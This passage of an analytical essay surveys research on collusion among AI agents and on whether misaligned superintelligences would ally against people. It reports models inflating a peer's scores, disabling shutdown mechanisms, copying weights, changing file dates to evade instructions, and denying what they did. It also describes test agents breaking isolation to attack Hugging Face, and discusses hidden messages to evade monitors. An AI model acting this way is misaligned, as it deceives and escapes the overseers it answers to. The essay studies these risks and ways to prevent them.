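The two models that had refused the tools did so partly because of how they were described. Zeng and Rudzicz offered the same tools again in neutral language, still describing them as private and exclusive but no longer as unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then accepted the channel every time and the hints about half the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent. Both models accepted ordinary analysis and guidance tools, offered in similar language, at most 37 per cent of the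 time, so they were not simply accepting any tool they were offered.

Wording could also make models refuse. When the offer raised ethical concerns about the tool, the larger models' acceptance rates fell to between 0 and 16 per cent. Three of the four small models still accepted more than half the time.

Newer models are just as sensitive to wording. The table gives the percentage of 50 offers that each model accepted.

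| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

OpenAI's newer models refused the unfair channel far more often than GPT-4.1 did. But Claude Opus 5 accepted it every time, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. These results show no clear trend towards safer or more dangerous models.

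Zeng and Rudzicz also told some agents that an outside evaluator could inspect their decision, and others that the evaluator could not. Claude Sonnet 5 refused everything whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one who could not see the decision. Claude Opus 5 accepted the unfair channel 20 per cent of the time when the evaluator could inspect its choice. The researchers used five versions of the prompt, which differed only in the players' names and small details of wording. The reported spread implies that Opus 5 always accepted with one version and never with the other four.

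The researchers later asked models that had accepted a neutral offer whether they had done so. Three of the four newer models sometimes denied it, in 72 of 456 reports overall. Almost all of these denials came when the questioner had no way to check. Claude Opus 5 never denied it. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied having accepted tools that were fair and open to everyone, so its denials don't show that it thought it had done something wrong.

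Even on a charitable reading of the neutral results, these models don't reliably work out for themselves who will lose from an arrangement. Private messages between partners are normal in many games, so a model that hears nothing about unfairness may see no reason to object. But the model had the rules of Liar's Bar, and it takes little thought to see what two players could do with a private channel. This failure is a problem in practice because, as Zeng and Rudzicz point out, somebody who wants agents to collude has no reason to call the tool unfair.

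### Protecting another model from shutdown

The agents in those games helped a partner to benefit themselves. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models would help another AI agent when the user's task called for something else. A fictional company, OpenBrain, asks a model to do a routine job, and the model discovers that doing it properly will lead to the other agent's shutdown. In one scenario, the model is asked to mark 20 of the other agent's answers, which are bad enough to fail, and company policy is to shut down any agent that scores below a threshold. In another, the model is asked to clear a server that holds the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

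The model also gets a memory file that describes 47 past rounds of games between the two agents, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and gives the other agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models sometimes protected the other agent by inflating its marks, switching off the shutdown mechanism, following the rules only when they expected monitoring, or copying its weights to another server. They did this more for agents that had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99 per cent, but they also did it for uncooperative ones. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting other models (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

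To avoid counting general leniency as protection, Potter and colleagues took the rate at which a model inflated marks under threat of shutdown and subtracted the rate in a version of the task that did not mention shutdown. For example, a model that inflated the marks in 30 of 50 runs with the threat and in 10 of 50 without it would score 40 per cent.

The same team's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, includes a full record of one case. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to move only files updated in 2025 or later before a server closed. The other agent's weights dated from 2024, so Gemini changed the date on the file and moved it with the rest. Its final report honestly described what it had done and gave the high trust score as the reason, but the user learned of this only after the move.

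Some models openly refused the task instead. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so especially often, sometimes because they considered the shutdown unethical. An open refusal also hinders human oversight, but the user at least knows the job still needs doing.

### Are the models siding with other AI systems?

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by other researchers, suggests that loyalty among AI systems does not explain these results. It kept the scenario and the history of past dealings the same but replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, it found no significant difference between how much the models protected the human and how much they protected the AI agent.

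This is evidence against a special loyalty to other AI systems, though a study of this size could miss a modest difference in how the models treat the two. The models may be lenient toward anyone they have reason to like, as a human manager might be, but the company gets a false report whichever explanation is right.

The replication confirmed that, in most scenarios, models protect trusted partners more than untrusted ones. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter's team then reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up and could not reproduce its own earlier figures, perhaps because Google had changed the model in the meantime. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than any particular percentage.

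The follow-up also made models choose between an AI agent and a person. The model had to clear a server that held the agent's weights and a human partner's important files, but the other server had room for only the weights or the files. The agent and the person both had a trust score of 9.5. In some runs, the model made room for both by moving other company files. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete an archive of customer records that the company had to keep by law, apparently also to make room. So a model that tries to protect everyone it works with may still harm outsiders, in this case the company's customers.

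### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

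METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers. According to Zeng and Rudzicz's summary, OpenAI's own report attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model that pursued misaligned strategies for solving difficult tasks. Neither account requires the agents to have been hostile to people or loyal to each other.

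This is the clearest case so far of large-scale cooperation that harmed both an outsider and the agents' own principal. If one agent's good score did not lower another's, the agents needed a way to communicate but had little to bargain over, much like misaligned systems with a shared goal.

About 500 of the agents did not take part in the attack. It would be encouraging if they had refused, but we can't tell from the numbers whether they did or were just busy with something else. We also can't estimate from one incident how often agents would behave this way. But the incident is a counterexample to the claim that unwanted cooperation happens only when researchers set up a scenario to provoke it.

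### When agents use up what they share

Agents can also harm people by failing to cooperate. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim, in which language-model agents share a resource that renews itself if they don't take too much. Even the best model kept the resource from running out in fewer than 54 per cent of runs, and most models failed altogether.

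Without communication, the agents overused the resource by 22 per cent. For example, suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles, up to a maximum of 100 tonnes. They can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 22 per cent more, they catch 61 tonnes in the first month and leave 39, which grows to 78. In the second month they catch another 61 and leave 17, which grows to 34, so in the third month there are not enough fish for everyone to make the usual catch.

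Piatti and colleagues suspected that the agents could not foresee the long-term effects of taking too much. Prompting them to consider what would happen if everybody did the same helped the resource last four months longer. Agents that could talk to each other also did better.

Greater capability may not be enough to solve this problem, as Hammond and colleagues warn about agents whose aims conflict. Newer models plan far better than the models of 2024, so they should have much less trouble if poor foresight was the whole problem. But an agent with more foresight might also notice that it can take more than its share as long as the others hold back. Researchers have since studied elected leaders, punishment and reputation as ways to keep groups of agents from collapsing, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) continues this work with agents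 that govern themselves.

The Cleanup experiment shows that unwanted cooperation between some players can occur alongside too little cooperation in the group. Two players formed a close alliance, and the rest of the group then did almost nothing to maintain the river that everyone's apples depended on. Like a bribe in Muthukrishna's experiment, the alliance benefited two players at the expense of the group. The researchers gave a private channel to two players and offered nothing similar to all four, so the result doesn't show that AI agents form small alliances more easily than large ones.

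### A lasting tendency or a reaction to the test?

If a model has a lasting tendency to collude, it should behave much the same when researchers change details that don't affect the stakes. By this standard, several small models have a strong tendency to accept secret tools. They accepted the tools regardless of what the offer said about fairness or its source, and most still accepted more than half the time when the offer raised ethical concerns. The larger models' refusals were much less stable.

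Earlier experiments on AI systems that resist their own shutdown show the risk of drawing broad conclusions from one prompt. According to Fortune, Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that the models' scheming in those experiments came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, the scheming almost disappeared.

Potter and colleagues did not tell models to protect anyone, but their scenarios contained other cues. Models read that another agent was their trusted partner and soon afterwards found that they were about to delete it, so they might have guessed that they were expected to save it. The standard prompt also told models that they did not need permission to complete the task, which may have encouraged them to act on their own.

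The follow-up study partly answered this objection. It reproduced the behaviour in two programs that developers use for real work, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in one and the Chinese model GLM 5 in the other. The weights in these tests were fake. In 16 runs the agents found that the file was almost entirely zeros, and in two of those they also found the script that disguised its size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour after these discoveries. If the agents had been playing along with an obvious story, we might expect them to act differently once they found evidence that the weights were fake, but 16 runs are too few to settle the question.

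Misunderstood instructions are unlikely to explain the behaviour of at least one of the models. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* reports that in 99 per cent of the cases where the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 protected another agent, its written reasoning included an acknowledgement that this conflicted with the instructions and a justification for doing it. A language model sorted the transcripts, so this figure may contain some errors.

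Other results in the replication suggest that models do not all share one tendency. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect other agents more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected other agents more often than larger ones, though not at every step in size. The smallest model often skipped the memory file, so it had no information about its past with the other agent. The researchers had to add a reminder to read the file before they could test whether the model would protect that agent.

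They also tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of training after it had learned to predict text. Its combined rate for the four kinds of protective behaviour hardly changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 per cent). But by the end it copied weights less often (down from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent) and more often behaved differently when unmonitored (up from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent). A developer who checked only for copied weights would have thought training had mostly solved the problem. This is one small model, and larger ones may not follow the same pattern.

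Sensitivity to the prompt is not much comfort, because agents at work also receive prompts, and many will have files about their past dealings with other agents. If a few words determine whether a model colludes, the people who deploy it may unknowingly choose words that lead it to collude. But the sensitivity also means we can infer very little from a rate of 99 per cent in one scenario about how often the same thing will happen in an ordinary office.

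### Copies of one model and mixed groups

Agents don't have to be copies of each other to collude. In the games that Zeng and Rudzicz ran, different models, such as Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, formed alliances and finished far ahead of the other players. Models also protected human employees, which suggests that they don't need to see a partner as similar to themselves before they bend the rules for it.

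A mixed group may still be safer, because one refusal can prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted the secret hints every time but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97 per cent of cases. Claude always refused, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. The same thing happened to DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as willing to collude, but 97 per cent of its offers succeeded because it nearly always picked GPT-4.1.

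A rough calculation shows how much using different models could reduce collusion. Suppose ten of twelve models always agree to collude and two always refuse. Two different models picked at random will both agree 68 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for two copies of one randomly picked model. The gap grows with the size of the group. Five different models will all agree only 32 per cent of the time, while the figure for five copies of one model is still 83 per cent.

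Copies of a model can also all refuse, so a group made up entirely of copies of a reliable model would be safer than a mixed group. However, it is hard to know which model is reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have seemed reliable after it refused every unfair offer, but a group of its copies might all have accepted the private channel when nobody called it unfair.

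## Would misaligned AI systems side with one another against people?

Collusion fails if the chosen partner refuses, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when GPT-4.1 offered it secret hints. Some people hope to exploit this need for a willing partner in AI systems far more powerful than today's. If several such systems are misaligned, they probably have different goals from each other as well as from us. A developer could then have one system check another's work and reward the checker for reporting problems.

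Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rejects this plan in *AGI Ruin*. He expects advanced AI to kill everyone if its development continues as it is. If there were 20 superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people at almost every task) with 20 different goals, he thinks they would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

In his example, one system designs microscopic machines for people but secretly wants to make as many staples as possible. A second system checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer can promise half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. This gives the checker a reason not to report the design, though people might expect it to because it has no interest in staples.

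Suppose, with invented numbers, that people offer a checker resources worth 1 to it for reporting honestly, that the designer's promise of half the universe is worth 1,000 to it, and that a checker that stays silent gets nothing if the plot fails. The checker does better to stay silent if there is more than a one in 1,000 chance that the plot succeeds and the designer keeps its promise. People can hardly outbid a designer that offers a share of everything they own. They would have a better chance with a checker that is content with little. If half the universe were worth only 2 to it, it should report the design unless it had a better than even chance of getting that half. With a greedier checker, people have to make the plot less likely to work or the promise harder to believe.

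### Why they might trust each other

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis gives several reasons the AIs might trust one another. One is that better reasoners may think more alike. People reason differently partly because they make different mistakes, but superintelligences would make fewer mistakes about the same facts, so even those that started out very different might come to reason in much the same way. Each could then predict the others' decisions from its own. If one decides to join a plot and share the gains, it can expect the others to do the same, even if they never communicate.

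The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how alike two agents must be for cooperation to make sense. Suppose an agent thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability *q*. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 3*q* on average, and defecting is worth *q* + 4(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better if *q* is above two thirds. Two superintelligences that reason alike might easily exceed that. If a person and a superintelligence can't predict each other at all, *q* is one half and neither has reason to cooperate.

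This only works if an agent treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. If it takes the other's choice as already settled, it will defect, however similar the two are. Good reasoning about facts also doesn't settle how two systems should divide a universe when each wants more of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that bargaining between powerful AI systems could fail catastrophically, and that aligning them would not be enough to prevent this. Like Clifton's two countries, the systems might commit themselves to incompatible demands.

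Yudkowsky relies more on systems inspecting each other's code. The checker has to verify that the designer is committed to sharing, and he says agents of merely human intelligence couldn't do this. Conitzer and Oesterheld give examples of programs that cooperate by reading each other's code, but those programs are simple. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers that people understand only in part, so the checker would need to be much better at this than we are. It would also have to know that the code it sees is the code its partner is running. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises this doubt and leaves open whether it would cripple negotiations.

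The two systems could rely less on promises if they built a joint successor. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared their choice to that of two companies deciding whether to merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts without knowing everything the other side knows. A merger avoids some of these problems, but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the larger company serves its owners. AI systems might avoid that problem too by building a third system that has both their goals. They could transfer their resources to it gradually, so that neither gains much by cheating along the way.

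In the usual proposal, the two AI systems build a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their goals, such as *w* × paperclips + (1 − *w*) × staples. The weights alone don't guarantee a fair split. If a kilogram of metal makes equal numbers of either, a successor with *w* = 0.51 will make only paperclips. To split the metal fairly, the systems would have to divide it in advance or toss a coin for all of it. Agents that can already build a successor they both trust could solve these problems.

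Ruthenis argues that people could not sign such a deal because in this scenario they haven't solved alignment. They can't write their own values into the successor or check whose values it has. People might also lose the protection of the law. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that powerful machines would respect our property if they used the same laws to keep peace among themselves. But *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that systems that merge don't need laws for that.

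If the systems can exchange any text, they might hide messages in odd phrasing or unusual programming habits that only another superintelligence would notice. A developer could use another system to look for these messages, but Ruthenis replies that the first one it finds may be a convincing argument for siding with the other systems.

### Talking to each other more than to us

Ruthenis also has a simpler argument that doesn't assume superintelligence. Oligarchs who hate each other still exploit a country's poor together, and rival executives unite against outsiders. Ruthenis thinks this happens because the powerful talk to each other more often and more easily than to the weak.

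In the essay's main illustration, a member of a pre-industrial tribe tries to play two colonising nations off against each other. The tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection, and that nation seriously considers the offer. But before the first nation next meets the tribe, it meets its rival several times to argue about territory and trade. To win a small point, it hints that the tribe dislikes the rival. The rival becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work and the tribe's offer less valuable. Eventually the rival discovers the scheme and makes a better offer of its own.

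Each step is ordinary bargaining, so AI systems could do the same without being smarter than people, if they dealt with each other much faster than with us. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* suggests that they could exchange parts of their internal representations instead of putting everything into words, and agree on a copyright licence within seconds. They might also become strict about contracts and avoid human partners who miss a deadline by five seconds. Different models have already formed alliances in a card game using only a private channel.

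But frequent communication doesn't always make parties allies. In a reply to Ruthenis's essay, a critic objects that colonial powers mostly fought and raced each other and cooperated very little, and that native peoples took sides in their wars. The critic says the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and that their choice of allies probably mattered. When Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples ended up better off, the critic did not claim that they generally had. Rivalry among colonial powers seems to have won some native peoples time and better terms, but it protected them poorly in the long run.

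*Cooperation with and between AGIs* offers some less violent comparisons. Cats have trained people to feed them and often to pay for their medical care, but people also cooperate to spay cats, and cats have no way to influence that. The Amish have done better with the society around them. They negotiate lower medical fees by promising not to sue, and the promise is credible because anyone who starts a lawsuit has to leave the community. They thrive in North America, though they couldn't sustain their culture in Europe. Their success suggests that a weaker group gets better terms if it can make promises that others believe. But the Amish and their doctors are human and live under the same courts, which makes their promises much easier to judge than an AI system's would be.

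### Can designers prevent an alliance?

In *On heterogeneous objectives*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano shows how persistent collusion can be. In his example, two agents each have a chance to steal a cookie every day, which is worth 1 to the thief. If the other agent interferes, it gains 1 and the thief loses 2. If each agent can commit to interfering only if the other does, both will steal every day. Without such commitments, we might expect no thefts, because each agent profits from stopping the other.

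Agents that can't make commitments can still collude if they meet every day. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each can tolerate the other's thefts so that the other keeps tolerating its own. A designer could let the agents meet only once, but they might still collude by signaling or by simulating each other's reasoning.

Christiano nevertheless doubts that collusion is inevitable, because it depends on how developers train the agents. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, takes each situation as given and adjusts the agent in whatever direction would have improved its score. If the agent let a theft pass, a version that stopped it would have scored 1 more, so training favours that version. The agent gets no credit for any favour the other might do in return. For well-behaved mathematical problems there is a guarantee, which applies to any fixed alternative to the agent:

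agent's total loss ≤ alternative's total loss in the same situations + regret

Loss measures how badly each one did. Regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the agent's average disadvantage shrinks towards zero.

Neural networks are not well-behaved in this sense, as Christiano acknowledges. The reasoning also assumes that developers train agents on each action separately, but an agent that learns from the final result of a long task can get credit for favours its partner returned along the way. The guarantee is about the score that training rewards, whereas Yudkowsky assumes a system may come out of training with some other goal.

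Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that designers have many ways to prevent collusion among AI systems. In his view, collusion is easy among a few similar systems that communicate freely, meet repeatedly and know that the others are in the same position. It is much harder among many different systems that have limited communication, make one-off decisions and know little about their situation. Designers largely control these conditions, and many of the choices that prevent collusion also improve the systems' answers.

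In Yudkowsky's example, people could ask several different systems for designs and send each design to a dozen critics that other teams had trained. Each critic would see only the design and a question about it, answer once, and keep no memory. The designer would not know which systems were checking its work or what goals they had, and one honest report would be enough to expose it.

Another reply to Ruthenis makes a similar point based on ordinary software practice. A system might check a hospital patient's next five minutes of care, lose all memory of it, and milliseconds later check whether a building is structurally sound. It would have no information about who had asked or whether anyone was watching.

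Systems that reason alike could still cooperate without any memory of each other. Drexler relies on differences between the systems to prevent this. He argues that a system clever enough to guess that others like it exist should also guess that some of its critics differ from it, which makes a plot risky.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so the failure of one arrangement doesn't refute him. But such arrangements protect people only if developers choose one that works and maintain it, and OpenAI failed to keep its agents isolated before the attack on Hugging Face. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* considers the burden bearable but doubts that a typical software developer would accept it without widespread concern about collusion. It gives Drexler's ideas a 50 per cent chance of giving people time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice.

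Yudkowsky accepts that people might get fairly weak AI systems not to cooperate with one another, but he asks how people could use those systems to save themselves from stronger ones built six months later. Drexler would use the weaker systems to design and test defences, and put those in place before a hostile system could gather resources of its own. So the two also disagree about how much people could achieve with limited systems in a short time, and better evidence about collusion would not settle that.

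### Systems that partly want what people want

The argument so far assumes that every AI system is equally indifferent to people. One critic of Ruthenis thinks this is unlikely. Some systems will probably be partly aligned, and their shared concern for people would make them natural allies. The misaligned systems, which have little in common, would then ally against them out of necessity. The critic compares this with the Second World War, in which the Allies had democracy in common and the Axis powers would probably have fought each other if they had won.

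The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union was a dictatorship and did much of the fighting on the Allied side. It had signed a pact with Germany and changed sides only when Germany invaded. A common enemy seems to have mattered at least as much as common values. People could therefore gain some AI systems as allies if both faced the same threat, but the alliance might not outlast it.

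Bargaining among partly aligned systems might also correct some of their errors. Suppose two systems want to preserve people, but one wants to remove their capacity for pleasure and the other wants to greatly increase it. They could compromise by preserving people and leaving that capacity unchanged. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* considers the extreme case of an astronomical number of systems with roughly human values, independent random errors and equal bargaining power. Their consensus should closely match what people want.

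The errors would have to be largely independent, though. Suppose 100 systems each typically miss the human target by 10 units. If their errors are independent, the average of their goals misses by about 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it misses by about 7. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* calls it wildly optimistic to expect mostly uncorrelated errors. That seems right, because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods.

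A partly aligned system could also be at a disadvantage in forming alliances. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that a system that lets people shut it down or change it could not merge with one that doesn't. The other system would have little reason to accept a deal that people could later undo. This safety feature might therefore keep the most trustworthy systems out of a powerful coalition, and developers who care about winning would have a reason to remove it.

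### What people have to offer

If Yudkowsky's 20 systems divided the universe equally, each would get 5 per cent, or about 4.8 per cent if they gave people an equal share. The systems would gain by including people if human opposition would otherwise reduce their chance of success from certainty to below about 95 per cent. People who control power stations, chip factories and armies could plausibly reduce it that much, but people in a world that AI systems already run might not. The systems could also promise people a share, then break the promise and keep the full 5 per cent each.

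AI systems might also find people worth keeping as producers. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers a superintelligence that doesn't care about people but wants their zinc. No government can punish it, but people can move some of their production to the territory of a rival superintelligence that would take less.

If the local system seizes all the zinc, it gets *S* now and only *s* in each later period, because some people flee. If it takes a moderate amount *T* each period, they stay. With γ again as the weight on a payoff one period later, the system does at least as well by restraining itself when

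γ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

For example, if *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, restraint is worthwhile when γ is at least one half. A system that could last indefinitely might well be that patient.

Collusion between the superintelligences would leave people unable to escape. Thompson argues that a patient system would still avoid taking everything, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. The inequality stays the same, but *s* is now what the system can take from a population it has already plundered. This result is not very reassuring, because Thompson says the same logic applies to a system that enslaves people and keeps them healthy enough to work.

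The model also depends on people being worth the resources they use. Thompson points out that a superintelligence may have better uses for its computing power than making zinc, so it could gain by leaving that work to people even if it could do it better. But people need land, food and energy. If machines could make more zinc with the same resources, the system would do better to replace the people, much as farmers replaced horses with tractors.

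Thompson's model shows that people could cooperate with a superintelligence without understanding its code. They only have to notice when it robs them and respond. Yudkowsky's claim that people can't take part in coordination schemes among superintelligences is more convincing for one-off deals that depend on reading code than for repeated trade. But such trade lasts only as long as the systems expect to need people, and a system about to replace its human suppliers would have little reason to treat them well.

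One reason to prefer several powerful AI systems to one is that people would have a chance to escape. *The Polarity Problem* suggests that outcomes with several such systems are likely to be safer for humanity. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already serves human interests, and presents it as an alternative to building a single dominant AI. The institute's book *Gaming the Future* expresses the hope that a variety of AI systems would check each other as the branches of the American government do. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* responds that the American system works only because politicians have limited ability to collude.

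### Which cooperative skills to promote now

If Yudkowsky is right, superintelligences will not need our help to cooperate, so research on cooperation matters mainly for the weaker systems that come before them. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* predicts that AI systems of roughly human intelligence will be poor at making elaborate deals, because evolution selected people heavily for understanding each other and developers will probably not select AI systems for this. But researchers who train agents in mixed-motive games are applying a very similar selection pressure. Their work could shorten the period in which people can play AI systems off against each other.

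Ruthenis's argument about contact is a stronger reason to improve communication between AI systems and people than to improve it among the systems themselves. Faster protocols for agents would widen the gap unless people had trustworthy delegates that could keep up. In the story of the tribe, an interpreter at every meeting between the two nations would have been more useful than a cleverer scheme.

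In Drexler's view, the effect depends on which systems acquire the skills. Agents that write software together benefit from recognising each other's habits and keeping their promises, but the systems that review the software should probably not share that training. A reply to *Collusion is just cooperation that you don’t like* distinguishes collusion from cooperation in another way, by defining collusion as a secret agreement. Under that definition, agents that share a message board are cooperating as long as they are happy to tell an outsider what they are doing. Developers could reward openness in present systems, whose messages people can mostly follow, but this would help less if the systems could hide a second meaning in messages that anyone could read.

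Someone who expects partly aligned systems to form an alliance has more reason to promote cooperative skills, including ways for a system to prove what its goals are. Such proofs would help partly aligned systems find one another and keep out impostors. They would also help systems with no concern for people make deals with one another, even if their goals differed. The benefit to people therefore depends on which kind of system is more numerous and powerful when the skills spread.

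## Is peace between misaligned AI systems better for people than conflict?

Misaligned AI systems that don't join forces against people may fight one another, which could help people. One system might expose what another has been hiding. Both might use up resources they could have turned against people, and either might offer people better terms in return for support. But the systems might also destroy the power stations, farms and ports that keep people alive, or threaten to make people suffer unless they get their way.

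Suppose, with invented numbers, that two misaligned AI systems might take over the world together, which would do people 100 units of harm, or fight a war, which would do 40. Suppose also that better cooperation between the systems raises the chance of a joint takeover from 10 to 15 per cent and lowers the chance of war from 20 to 5 per cent.

| | Without better cooperation | With better cooperation |
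|---|---|---|
| Chance of joint takeover | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of war | 20% | 5% |
| Expected loss if war costs people 40 | 18 | 17 |
| Expected loss if war costs people 30 | 16 | 16.5 |

The higher chance of takeover adds 5 to the expected harm to people, and the lower chance of war subtracts 6, so cooperation leaves them better off by 1. If the harm from the war were only 30, the lower chance of war would subtract 4.5, and cooperation would leave people worse off by 0.5. The two effects balance when a war is a third as bad for people as a takeover.

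The answer depends only on how much the two chances change, so a pessimist who expects the chance of takeover to rise from 60 to 65 per cent gets the same answer as an optimist who expects it to rise from 1 to 6 per cent. But small errors in the changes can reverse the answer. If the harm from a war is 40, cooperation does harm if it raises the chance of takeover to 17 per cent but not if it raises it to 15, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely.

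The harm war would do to people is just as uncertain, partly because the winner might take over on its own. If half of all wars ended that way, people would lose 70 on average from a war, and cooperation would leave them better off by 5.5.

Cooperative skills might not make war less likely. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton extends his earlier worry about threats, warning that making them even slightly more credible could increase the losses from conflict. For example, a system whose threats nobody believes has little reason to make any. If half its targets believe it, it may make 20 threats and carry out the 10 that weren't believed. If all of them believe it and give in, it never has to carry one out.

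Conflict can also be much milder than war. A system that reports a rival's sabotage to their developer is in conflict with that rival, and people benefit from the report and lose almost nothing. Ideally, misaligned systems would report each other constantly and never fight, but the hostility that leads to reports could also lead to war.

### Small countries between great powers

People caught between powerful AI systems would be in a similar position to small countries caught between great powers. Poland suffered when its neighbours cooperated. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves in three agreements between 1772 and 1795, and it regained its independence only in 1918, after the First World War had brought down all three monarchies. But Belgium benefited when the great powers agreed in 1839 to respect its neutrality. France and Prussia both left it alone when they went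 to war in 1870, though Germany broke the agreement in 1914 and invaded Belgium to reach France.

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that countries lying between two rivals have been more likely than others to lose their independence. She argues that each rival might be content to leave the country alone, but fears that the other will seize it first. If the rivals could make promises that both believed, the country would be safer. Similarly, people could be safer if powerful AI systems got better at making promises that the others believed, provided that the systems used this skill to agree to leave people alone rather than to divide up what people own.

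Rivalry helps third parties most when it stops short of war. During the Cold War, Egypt got Soviet money for the Aswan High Dam after the United States withdrew its offer. But Korea and Vietnam suffered wars in which the superpowers backed opposite sides, and a direct war between the superpowers could have started by mistake. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists misread actions among the causes of conflict it expects between AI systems, and gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

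In Thompson's model, people can move their production to a rival superintelligence, and this competition is also peaceful. Thompson argues that people would have some bargaining power even against a system with no long-term interest in them, because they could withhold what they have yet to produce. That would give the system a reason to trade on credit instead of stealing. If this is right, people lose less when the systems make peace, because they don't depend entirely on rivalry for protection.

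However, history may make people's position look better than it is. Great powers wanted the inhabitants of small countries as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even Poland's conquerors had reason to keep most Poles alive. AI systems that could run an economy without people would have no such reason, whether at war or at peace.

### Threats against people's welfare

The Center on Long-Term Risk worries most about outcomes that might be worse than extinction, and its case for reducing conflict between AI systems depends heavily on the danger of threats. Suppose one system cares about people, or answers to a government that does, and a second system doesn't. The second could demand resources and threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds in computers unless it gets them. If the first has bound itself never to give in to threats and the second has bound itself always to carry them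 out, the suffering happens even though neither system wanted it.

A threat like this works only against somebody who cares about the victims. A system that wants only staples and one that wants only paperclips would threaten each other's factories. Similarly, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton write in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that conflict between AI systems can greatly reduce the value of the future when at least one of the systems is aligned enough to care what people want. If every system ignores people, people would never have had the resources that the fighting wastes.

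This limits the argument for peace between systems that are all misaligned. The argument is much stronger when one side is partly aligned, or when people still control something worth extorting. It also applies to a system that wants others to suffer for its own satisfaction, since that system has a reason to cause suffering even if its opponent doesn't care about the victims.

The argument also requires that developers can reduce the risk of conflict even if alignment fails. Clifton calls this condition "Intent Alignment isn't Necessary". If it is false, people who worry about AI conflict should work on alignment instead.

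The Center on Long-Term Risk gives some reason to think the condition could be true. Preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing it and also getting everything else people want. People also can't leave all the work to trustworthy AI assistants, because alignment might fail before they have any. But the Center concedes that preventing conflict between misaligned systems may be harder than making misalignment less likely.

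### The same facts, different priorities

Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether they want misaligned systems to cooperate. The Center acknowledges that preventing catastrophic conflict is more clearly important to people who prioritize reducing suffering than to others concerned with the long-run future.

To see why, suppose the invented example has a third outcome, in which a system carries out a threat of suffering on an astronomical scale. The chance of this is 0.10 per cent, and cooperation halves it to 0.05 per cent. The other chances are the same as before.

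| Main concern | Cost of takeover | Cost of war | Cost of carried-out threat | Effect of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival | 100 | 10 | 100 | −3.45 |
| People alive today | 100 | 50 | 100 | +2.55 |
| Preventing suffering | 100 | 50 | 10,000 | +7.50 |

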